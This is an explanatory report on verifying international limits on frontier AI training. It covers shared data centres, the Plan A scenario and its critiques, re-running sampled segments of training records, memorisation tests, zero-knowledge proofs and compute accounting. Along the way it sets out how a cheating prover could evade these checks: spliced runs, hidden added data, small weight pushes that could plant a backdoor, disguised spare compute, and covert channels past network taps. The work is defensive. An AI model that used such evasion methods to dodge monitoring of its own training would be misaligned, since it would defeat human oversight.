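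The most far-reaching option is a single international project that does all frontier training. Wasil and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 proposal by Hogarth, describe an agreement under which nations hand certain kinds of advanced AI development to a joint institution and make it illegal everywhere else. This would greatly simplify verification, because any large run outside the project would break the rules regardless of its code and data. Inspectors would still need to find hidden runs, and the project's members would have to agree on what to train, who could use the result and who could overrule the director. A national site with inspectors is the likelier first step because it leaves most of those decisions with whoever makes them now.

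### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China bring nearly all AI computing under mutual inspection and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

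Plan A begins with an inventory of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the plan, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went to licensed "white sites". To find existing chips, inspectors would visit the large data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

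All new training then stops while the governments negotiate, according to an outside summary, *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*. During this pause, the chips may still run finished models. Plan A would enforce the pause with equipment that each power installs in the other's facilities. Technicians would remove the fast network that connects the racks, tap the remaining connections and periodically wipe the machines' memory. The verifier would re-run samples of the recorded work.

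Removing the fast network would make ordinary training extremely slow. In the example run, the chips combine their corrections to the model every few seconds. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of corrections (about 400 gigabytes) would take 11 hours. Some training methods compress the corrections and exchange them less often, which would shorten the delay considerably, but it is uncertain how well these methods work at the scale of frontier training.

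After the negotiations, existing companies would resume training inside the monitored sites. Both governments would raise a ceiling on the models' capabilities at the same rate. Companies would have to publish their algorithms and give access to their models, a rule that Plan A calls "total research transparency". But training at full speed needs the fast network again, so the auditors would lose one of their simplest safeguards at the sites where new models are made and would have to rely more on checks of the code and data. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

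Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how "mutually assured compute destruction", as Plan A calls it, is meant to keep either side from breaking the deal. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country, much like the expiring licences in Petrie's design. If China detected American cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The United States could do the same to those in Canada if China cheated.

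### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Plan A lets the number of chips grow while holding back software. Forethought estimates that total computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI systems could use all those chips to improve AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power would speed up this process about fivefold. On that basis, a burst of progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

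The victim would therefore have to detect cheating and respond within days, perhaps hours. Meanwhile, the cheat could be copying its weights out of the site and flying in troops to defend the buildings. To make such a defence harder, Forethought suggests barring each country's military from the area around its own data centres. It also points out that the threat becomes more complicated once a third power reaches the frontier. If some of Europe's data centres were within America's reach and others within China's, neither country could disable all of them alone.

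Forethought's main worry is that the victim would decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches an attack expects retaliation. In Plan A, a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own, which is a reason not to attack them. Plan A also keeps some chips in storage outside the threatened sites, in proportion to what each country had before the deal. In 2040 China would have more than half as much working computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in storage. If China carried out the threat and the United States retaliated, China would end up much further behind than before.

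The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on how the two governments would settle disputes before they reached this stage. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until China gives way. The critic thinks no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if it thought its own economy could cope without chips better than its rival's could. Experts may also disagree about whether a dangerous AI project is under way, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

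One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better international procedure. The author also argued that transparency and deterrence would be significantly better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. That may be true once both are in place, but it doesn't address the critic's point about getting governments to sign. A treaty for a shared site would need at least a list of reasons for stopping a run and a deadline for deciding what happens next.

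The critic also fears surveillance, because Plan A's taps would give governments access to the unencrypted traffic of AI systems and let them read much of what people and businesses asked. The author answered that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with much stronger privacy for users. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also defends the plan against this charge. The objection is much weaker for a site used only for training, where the only customer conversations would be any in the training data.

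*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, collects doubts about whether either public would accept the arrangement. Kyle Corbitt cannot see Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres on their land, especially if the centres are also meant to be easy targets. thezvi does not think this would be an especially hard part of the problem if the economic terms were good enough, since peace treaties often contain concessions that had looked impossible. Others quoted think China would accept equality with the United States but not permanent inferiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. The plan's author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to.

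Some readers of Plan A would rather limit chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying many existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a new race would take 10 to 20 years to get going if the deal failed. An author of the plan called this "plausibly as good or better", but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain a larger advantage if nobody else had many. Forethought prefers to ban new chip factories and data centres at first and let software improve slowly. Governments could build more later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres.

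### Theft by the partner or another tenant

Methods would be harder to protect than weights at a shared site, because people can remember them. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Those three governments were allies, but at a site shared by rivals, the verifier's staff might include intelligence officers.

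The prover can reduce the risk by letting the verifier's staff handle hardware but not source code, and by leaving code checks to software that reports only the result. This would limit what the verifier's experts could investigate. Plan A instead makes companies publish their algorithms, which leaves fewer methods to steal. Forethought objects that China would then catch up in algorithms and nearly catch up in computing power, and would be in a stronger position if the deal collapsed. Publication would also help any hidden project outside the sites.

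The weights are easier to guard because they can leave only over the limited connection or through the gates. Astral Codex Ten describes searching everyone who enters or leaves Plan A's sites for USB drives. Both sides should also watch failed drives and chips being destroyed inside the perimeter, since a technician could smuggle out part of a checkpoint on a disk marked as broken.

If several developers used the site in turn, one might find another's data on the machines. The developers would have to wipe every chip and drive between runs and prove that nothing remained. In an initial test by Amodo, this took about 24 hours for one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A day's delay between runs would cost the example site $600,000, which developers could bear. They could hardly accept that much leftover data, because the example run's checkpoint takes up only 2.8 terabytes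 and could be part of it. Removing the drives from the racks before the next tenant arrived might be the simplest solution.

### Seizure by the host

A host with soldiers nearby could seize the site in an hour, gaining the chips and perhaps the model they were training. The states could prepare by encrypting every stored checkpoint with a key split between them, so that neither could read it alone. The weights in the chips' working memory would still be exposed, but most of that memory empties soon after the power goes off. The partner's circuit breaker would therefore help protect the model as well as stop the run.

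A lock based on expiring licences or "continue" messages could make the seized chips useless for a time. But once the host had the chips in its own laboratories, it could try to remove the lock without inspectors watching. The lock would need to hold only until the chips were obsolete, but even a few years is a long time to withstand daily attacks by a national laboratory.

A host can also keep the site running and withhold what it produces. Iran helped to finance Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France, in the 1970s, but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Partners in a training site could guard against this by agreeing that each would receive the finished model at the same time, or that both would have to approve every use of it. Neither rule would help much if the host had already expelled the other partner's staff.

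### Established companies and a single target

A site with 10,000 chips could host only twelve runs a year of the example's size. If states banned training at this scale everywhere else, whoever allocated those twelve places would decide which companies could compete. Today's leading developers would have the strongest applications, because they could point to earlier models and experienced staff. A fair system might reserve some places for newcomers and auction others, but an auction would favour the richest companies and reserved places would invite lobbying. Plan A's many sites would leave more room for competition than a single one, and its publication rule would let newcomers use the leaders' algorithms.

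Concentrating frontier training in one place would also allow a single missile, saboteur or long power failure to halt all of it. Several smaller sites would be safer, but each would need its own guards, taps and inspectors, and a run divided between them would have to send its corrections over long distances. Plan A deliberately makes data centres easy to destroy, which rules out strong defences around them.

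Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is quoted by thezvi as seeing an advantage in a threat that affects everyone, because a few powers could trigger a "global compute winter" but could not cut off only the people they disliked. The circuit breakers at a shared site could work the same way. Each side would have less reason to use its breaker in a trade dispute if doing so stopped every run in the building, including its own.

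### When the agreement ends

Agreements between rivals often end early, so a training site could easily still exist after the treaty that created it has ended. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Arms-control treaties usually let a country withdraw after giving notice, and START required six months' notice. A developer could finish six runs of the example's size in that time. The treaty for a shared site should therefore require all training to stop on the day either side gives notice, let the licences lapse, and reserve the notice period for dividing up the property.

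The chips are the hardest part to divide. Taking them home would give each side a ready-made cluster just as trust had broken down. Destroying them would waste hundreds of millions of dollars at the example site and many billions at a frontier one, and a government might refuse when the time came. Sealed storage in a third country would postpone the decision, but someone would have to guard the chips. If both sides had contributed equally and could take back only what they had brought, neither would gain many chips from the other by leaving, although their engineers would keep what they had learned from each other.

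The partners also need a rule for the trained models. Unless they have agreed to delete the models, each will want a copy, and inspectors can only confirm that the copies they know about have been deleted. This is another reason to keep the bandwidth of the outgoing connection low from the first day, while both sides still want the agreement to work.

### Talks between the United States and China

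The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly the same except that the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" in both places. In both versions, the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a direct line for reporting incidents.

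Ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Talks about testing methods could eventually help produce evaluation code that both sides accept. But the announced terms include no limits on training, no inspections and no shared data centre, and the plans for such sites described here come from researchers and commentators outside government.

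## Checking training records in a small shared data centre

Two governments could avoid most of these disputes by sharing only a verification cluster. The prover would train in its own data centre and submit only samples of its training record to the cluster for checking. No pair of rival states has built such a cluster, but researchers have tried some of the checks on small language models.

The idea comes largely from Shavit's 2023 proposal. He calls the record a training transcript, which consists of the code and settings, the data in the order used in training, and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few stretches. Jia and colleagues had proposed this method in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model.

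### From commitment to verdict

Suppose the prover divides the example run into 30,000 segments. Each takes 83 seconds on the full cluster and covers about 278 million tokens. The procedure would be:

1. Before the run, the prover hashes the code, the settings and the ordered data, and gives the hashes to the verifier.
2. During the run, the prover saves a checkpoint at the end of every segment and hands over its hash at once. All 30,000 hashes together take up about a megabyte.
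3. The verifier picks segments at random from those whose hashes it already has.
4. For each chosen segment, the prover brings the code, the data and the checkpoints from both ends into the shared cluster. The cluster hashes these files and compares the hashes with the commitments.
5. The cluster loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the segment's data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
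6. The cluster reports "passed" or "failed" and erases the files. A failure leads to an investigation.

The prover has to commit to its record before it knows which segments the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare only those. Shavit also suggests that verifiers build up secret collections of checks, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret.

A cluster of 100 chips would need 2.3 hours to repeat one segment, or 29 days to repeat 300. Two checkpoints and the text for one segment take up about five terabytes, so the data for a day's ten segments would fit on a few drives, which the prover could carry in by hand.

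In Shavit's design, the cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. Baker and colleagues add that it may need a large metal enclosure to block radio signals. These precautions matter because each of the verifier's 300 segments comes with a complete set of weights and the training code, even though the segments together contain only one per cent of the data. A checkpoint from the last day of the run is almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

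### What 300 samples can find

If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, its chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With one per cent false and 300 samples, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The re-runs take 1e23 FLOP, one per cent of the run's computing. The chance falls quickly if the prover cheats less:

| False segments out of 30,000 | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
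|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 30 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

The number of samples needed to detect a given share of falsified segments does not grow with the run, as MIRI's system overview points out. A run of 5e26 FLOP would have 1.5 million segments of the same size. Checking 300 would still give a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover that had falsified one per cent of them, and would use 0.02 per cent of the run's computing. But one per cent of that run is 5e24 FLOP, half as much as the whole example run. A verifier that wants to detect a fixed amount of hidden training therefore has to take more samples as runs grow.

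A single false segment covers 83 seconds, which is long enough to fine-tune the model on forbidden material. It could also hide weeks of training, because the checkpoint at its end might come from a different run on data that the prover never declared. Re-running randomly chosen segments would catch a single false one only one time in a hundred, so the verifier also needs tests that take little enough computation to apply to every segment.

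### Showing which data the model saw

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, based such a test on a quirk of language models. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well, and then gradually forgets some of it. They measure this effect for a text at a given checkpoint as:

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

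Loss is the model's prediction error, so a high memorisation value means the model predicts the text better than it should if it had never seen it. In an honest record, memorisation of a segment's texts jumps at the checkpoint right after the segment. If the prover invented the checkpoint or skipped the data, the jump is missing. The verifier needs to test only about one per cent of the texts in each segment. Choi and colleagues say their new tests take 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training, which for the example run means 130 chips for 29 days.

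A prover could also try to work backwards from a forbidden model. It might start from weights already close to the ones it wants, or arrange harmless texts so that each training step moves the weights toward the forbidden model's. The training record would pass a re-run, because training on those texts in that order does produce the forbidden model.

To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset. The prover hashes every text, combines the hashes with a short number of its choice, and hashes the result. The final hash seeds a public random-number generator, which determines the starting weights and shuffles the texts. Changing one character in any text produces an unrelated order. The prover has to settle on all its texts before it can know what the weights will be when the model reaches them, so it cannot tailor the texts to the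 weights. Shuffling also scatters any forbidden texts in the declared dataset across the whole run, so a sample of segments is a fair sample of the data.

They tested these tools on GPT-2, trained with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens, and simulated four ways of cheating:

- **Joining two runs.** The record switches from one run to another halfway through. The weights jump abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data.
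- **Smoothing over the join.** The prover fills the gap with averages of the two checkpoints. The weights now change gradually, but the invented checkpoints have not memorised the data that supposedly produced them.
- **Leaving data out.** The prover skips some of the declared texts. The memorisation test could tell honest segments from those that lacked as little as 5 per cent of their data.
- **Adding data.** The prover secretly trains on extra texts. The memorisation test misses this, because the verifier does not have the extra texts to test. Re-running the segment exposed it, even when the addition was only 5 per cent of computer code.

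Extra data in one segment also made the weights change more than usual, so the verifier knew which segment to check. But the random sample and the weight changes could both fail to reveal a modest addition to a few segments. The tools would therefore be fairly good at confirming most of a dataset but poor at ruling out a small, harmful addition.

GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, with about a 1,600th of the example model's parameters. The memorisation effect grew stronger in published models of up to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but weakened towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues call their tests an "opening proposal" and expect others to attack them. Researchers have already found ways to fool the original method of Jia and colleagues. A prover might, for instance, secretly lower the learning rate for a while to make a suspicious change in the weights look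 smaller.

Reinforcement learning is a larger gap, because the prover cannot hash material the model has not yet generated, and the shuffling defence needs a complete dataset. The verifier may still be able to re-run the training if the prover records the model's attempts and their scores, but would then also have to check that the model produced those attempts.

### When an honest re-run does not match

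Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A training step involves enormous numbers of such sums. Their order can vary each time, depending on which part of a chip finishes first, and a different type of chip may divide the work differently. The shared cluster also has only 100 chips to repeat what 10,000 chips did. The differences start in the last digits, but each step builds on the one before, so the two sets of weights gradually diverge.

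The verifier therefore has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. Choi and colleagues compare it with the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between the recorded and repeated results ÷ average distance from the starting checkpoint to each result

If the segment moved the weights by 10 units and the re-run ends 0.2 units away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is two per cent. Repeating honest segments several times shows how much error is normal. Under a strict limit, honest provers would fail too often. Even if each honest segment had only a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one false alarm among 300 would be 26 per cent.

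A generous limit gives the prover room to cheat. Choi and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect very small changes to the weights, which might be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). The prover might also push the weights slightly in the same direction in every segment. Rounding errors tend to cancel out over a long run, but 30,000 small pushes in one direction could add up. To catch this, the verifier would have to check whether the errors in different segments point the same way.

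Making the repetition exact would remove this room. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that forcing eight H100 chips to do their sums in a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The same slowdown would add between half a day and two and a half days to the example run. The slowdown could be much greater for models so large that several chips must share the work of one layer. When those chips exchange data, existing software with a fixed order loses 64 to 89 per cent of its bandwidth, and the paper proposes writing new software to avoid the loss.

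MIRI's overview instead proposes that the prover log whatever affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and how the chips divide the work. The verifier's machines could then reproduce the original order of the sums, even on different hardware. The overview reports success with this method on a finished model with 4 billion parameters, though the software still needs to become faster. Applying the method to training would also require reproducing the calculation of every change to the weights.

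Exact repetition also causes false alarms, because a single hardware error changes the hash of a checkpoint. Over 29 days, some of the example's 10,000 chips may well make errors that nobody notices. MIRI warns that a cheat could blame whatever the verifier found on a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides need to agree beforehand on what to do after a mismatch. They might repeat the segment on other machines, then check neighbouring segments, and open the prover's logs only if those checks also fail.

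### Storing the checkpoints

The prover has to keep every checkpoint that the verifier might ask for. One checkpoint of the example run takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 2.4 if the prover leaves out the low-precision copy of the weights, which it can recompute from the rest. At 2.4 terabytes each, 30,000 checkpoints take up 72,000 terabytes. If storage costs $20 a terabyte, that comes to $1.4 million, about eight per cent of the price of the run.

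Fewer, longer segments need less storage, but each takes longer to repeat. The table assumes that the prover falsified one continuous stretch covering one per cent of the run, or about seven hours.

| Segments | Length of each | Storage | Chance of discovery if re-runs use 1% of the run's computing | Computing needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 83 seconds | 72 petabytes | 95% | 1% of the run |
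| 3,000 | 14 minutes | 7.2 petabytes | 26% | 10% of the run |
| 300 | 2.3 hours | 0.72 petabytes | 3% | 63% of the run |

Segment length matters much less if the cheating is scattered. If the prover made 300 brief falsifications at random moments, a longer segment would be more likely to contain one, so re-running one per cent of the computing would catch the prover about 95 per cent of the time at any of the three lengths. The extra storage that short segments need is therefore justified mainly as a defence against cheating in one concentrated burst.

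The prover could store fewer checkpoints and recreate the others on request. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover repeat a chosen stretch of training on its own chips and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, until the segments between them are small enough for the verifier to re-run. In the example, the prover could hash all 30,000 checkpoints but keep only one every ten minutes, which would take 10 petabytes. Recreating the starting point of a chosen segment would then take the full cluster five minutes on average, or 25 hours for 300 segments. At the rent assumed earlier, that would cost $625,000, about half of what the prover saves on storage. This works only if the repetition is exact, because each recreated checkpoint has to match its hash.

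### Connecting the record to the chips

A training record can be internally consistent without describing what the prover's chips did. Shavit's proposal uses the chips' firmware to link the two. At random moments, the firmware copies the part of the weights that is in a chip's memory and stores a hash of it. The prover then has to present a training record that contains those weights. Because a state might alter the firmware, later designs add equipment outside the chips.

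Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips. Two use devices attached outside the chips, one kind to tap the network and the other to measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and a cheat would have to defeat all the layers in use.

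Shared clusters could support the two layers of outside devices by comparing samples of the tapped traffic with the declared work and re-running segments to check the declaration. The power sensors would then show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If the chips used more electricity than the declared run required, or took suspiciously long over it, the record is probably incomplete.

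Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology, but nobody can say how well they would work against a small and loyal team. The technical layers have more basic problems. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that trusted clusters still had to be built. They also called for tests for code and data that a prover had designed to fool a re-run, and a way to tell from the traffic between chips whether a cluster had done only what its owner claimed.

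The Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues divides the work similarly, with verification hardware at the prover's site and analysis in a mutually verified data centre. Both designs rely on equipment that both sides trust.

### A design without mutually trusted chips

MIRI's overview instead proposes that each side rely only on its own computers. Glass splitters, which both sides can inspect under a microscope, copy the light in the cables connecting the prover's machines to the outside. A network tap hashes the copied traffic and signs the hashes. Its circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it. The prover receives the same hashes as the verifier and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else.

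The prover keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each part of it was. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover then feeds the matching traffic into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room contains three small clusters from different suppliers, one for the prover, one for the verifier and one for a third party. Each cluster reassembles the files, re-runs the work and checks whether it was allowed. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

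The fast chips that re-run the calculations need not be trustworthy. A simple, secure computer gives them the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation and cannot just return the expected answer. The room might hold no more than three racks of equipment, and no confidential file would leave the prover's building, even encrypted.

The design suits running finished models better than training them. A few hundred chips can run a finished model on their own, so the taps around them record mostly questions and answers. Training links all the chips in the cluster. For the example run, the verifier could record only the data that enter the 10,000-chip cluster and the checkpoints that leave it, then rely on re-runs to establish what happened in between. Alternatively, it could tap the links inside the cluster as well.

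The prover might also try to bypass the taps, for example by sending radio signals or modulating the power supply. MIRI's overview proposes keeping such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, because blocking them completely would be far harder. That rate would be too slow to smuggle out a large model's weights, but short instructions could still get in.

Memory wiping would clear anything the prover had hidden on the machines before monitoring began or between jobs. The verifier fills all the memory with random data, which a computer cannot compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that kept anything else would not have room for all the random data, so it could not return every piece in time. Detecting 400 gigabytes of hidden weights in the example cluster's 800 terabytes of chip memory, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 6,000 requests.

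The prover could try to fetch a missing piece from another server. That takes one or two microseconds, compared with at most 0.2 microseconds from a machine's own memory. MIRI's author knows of no demonstration that a network probe can detect the difference. The overview estimates that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their fast memory and hours for their drives. Amodo's trial wipe was apparently incomplete.

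Some of the other parts are much further along. Companies already sell network taps, and the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. Researchers have designed simple circuits that hash data at high speed, though the author knows of no commercial product. A team at Rice University has built a filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it runs on a programmable switch, which a rival state could attack more easily than fixed circuits. Amodo is investigating whether glass splitters work reliably at the speeds of AI clusters.

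Nobody has yet put these parts together and invited a capable team to defeat them. The aim is a system that governments could install within weeks or months, for less than ten per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than one per cent. For the example's $300 million worth of chips, that means less than $30 million and ideally less than $3 million. The document is a working draft for experts to correct, so these are goals and not yet estimates.

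### Proofs that need no shared building

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing the private data it used. The proof is a short file that the verifier can check on its own computer, so the two sides would not need a trusted cluster. MIRI's overview treats this method as a fallback because producing the proof takes so much computation. It cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip can normally process that much text in under a second.

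Proving training would take even more computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that it would take about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. At that rate, proving one 83-second segment would take almost 17 times as much computing as the entire example run.

Their own design, published in June 2026, proves a random sample of the calculations instead of every operation. The prover hashes selected intermediate results throughout the run. When the verifier challenges a training step, the prover repeats it on its own chips, then proves that randomly chosen numbers from the step match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation. If one per cent of the numbers in a result were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error about once in 1e20 attempts. The proofs could also include a running total of FLOP, so the prover could not produce a valid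 proof for any step beyond an agreed limit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They estimate that it would add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that special verification chips would take six to ten years. Most of these figures are projections, apart from the slowdown caused by exact repetition. They list 13 open problems, the most serious of which is backpropagation. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof of the arithmetic that chips actually use, since they also mention a system that has proved single fine-tuning steps on much larger models after converting the arithmetic to a simpler form. If the problem cannot be solved, the design will have to change fundamentally.

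The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Together these make up a large part of frontier training today. The secure version of the design would still need network taps in the prover's building that the verifier owns, because without an independent record of the traffic, the prover could commit to a calculation that never took place. The prover would also see the verifier's test questions, since it does the calculations itself, so secret tests would still need a machine that both sides trust.

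### Testing the sampled checkpoints

The shared cluster is such a machine, and it already holds the checkpoints. After a re-run, the verifier's evaluation code could test the same weights for dangerous abilities and search the segment's data for forbidden material. Shavit proposes that the cluster also check the training settings and the finished model's performance on agreed benchmarks.

This arrangement also makes it harder to submit a doctored model. The prover would have to include the doctored checkpoint in its committed record, and the segments before and after it would fail a re-run. Random sampling would probably miss those two segments, so the verifier should always test the final checkpoint and re-run the segments on either side of any checkpoint it tests. At the speeds assumed earlier for generating text, 100 chips would need 11 hours to answer a billion tokens' worth of questions.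 A daily test of that size would require about 50 chips in addition to the 100 that do the re-running.

The main drawback is timing. If the verifier draws its samples only after the run has ended, the 100-chip cluster needs another 29 days to check them. By then the prover could have copied the finished model, put it to use or trained a successor from it. A 1,000-chip cluster would finish in three days, but a check that starts after the run is too late to prevent a dangerous model from being made.

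Drawing samples during the run would shorten the delay to about a day. The example run produces just over 1,000 segments a day, and the verifier could choose ten of them each evening. If the prover had spent the whole day training on undeclared data, every sample would fail. If it falsified one per cent of each day's segments, the chance of discovery would be about 10 per cent on the first day and 63 per cent after ten days. The prover could also delete each day's unsampled checkpoints after the draw, reducing storage from 72 petabytes to about 2.5. The verifier then couldn't apply better tests to old segments later, unless the prover kept a few from each day.

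Even if the verifier discovers a violation promptly, it cannot stop the training directly. It controls only the small cluster, and the training runs in another building, where the verifier cannot cut the power. It would have to persuade the prover to halt the run or use some other means, such as refusing to renew the chips' licences.

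## Training that is never declared

Pre-approval and shared data centres cover only the training runs that a prover declares. To rule out forbidden training elsewhere, the verifier needs to know where nearly all AI chips are and have evidence that the chips it has located were used only for permitted work.

The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Plan A predicts that 98.5 per cent of existing chips will be found. If the world had ten million chips, the missing 150,000 could finish the example run in two days.

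### Accounting for chip-hours

For known chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips run. The verifier confirms as many entries as it can and adds up their chip-hours, until the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

A site with the example's 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the example run takes 6.9 million of them. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, the verifier would have to account for 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours. For a run of 1e24 FLOP, the figure rises above 99 per cent. A prover that can train across sites could also combine the unexplained time at each. If 100 such sites each left 0.1 per cent of their chip-hours unexplained, the total would be 8.8 million chip-hours, more than the example run needs.

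The verifier can confirm some entries by re-running samples in a shared cluster. Chips that are switched off need no further explanation. For routine work, such as answering customers' questions, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors access to the code once, while sensors record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards, the inspectors would only check that the readings still match. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this method would take less than two years to develop. If the inspectors never saw the code, a prover could disguise training with a fairly small delay. If training normally kept the chips twice as busy as answering questions, the prover could train at half speed, and the example run would take 58 days instead of 29.

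The main gap between declared and actual compute comes from repeated calculations. Calculating how each weight should change requires intermediate results from the model's latest prediction. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again. A run declared at 1e25 FLOP may therefore have used 1.5e25, which would take 43 days on the example cluster.

A dishonest prover could claim to have repeated this work, keep the intermediate results in memory instead, and use the spare 14 days to train something else. It could then do 5e24 FLOP of undeclared training, five times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Re-running samples would not expose this, because the weights are the same whether or not the prover repeated the work. The verifier would need evidence from the prover's chips about which code they ran, or a rule limiting how much repetition a declared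 run may claim.

### Slower links between chips

Another approach is to show that a group of chips could not have taken part in a large training run, without having to establish what the chips were doing. Groups that train a model together must exchange updates to the model, while a group that answers questions only has to receive and send text. Limiting the data that flows in and out of each group could therefore block large training runs but still let the chips answer questions.

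Scher and Thiergart work this out for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with groups of 128 chips:

| Traffic in each direction | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with methods that cut communication 10,000-fold | 13.1 megabytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Processing text for users | 85 kilobytes |

The limit makes the connection about a hundred times too slow even for training methods that use less bandwidth. Loading the model would also take 75 days, so the operator would need a faster connection for short periods under supervision. Services that generate images or video might not work at all. But the verifier would need no access to code, only network equipment, cameras and inspections to check that nobody had added a cable. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take less than two years to introduce.

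The limit also doesn't prevent training inside a single group. At the example's speed, 128 chips would need more than six years for 1e25 FLOP, but only seven and a half months for 1e24. A treaty with a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP would therefore need smaller groups or additional checks.

### The size of site that a state could hide

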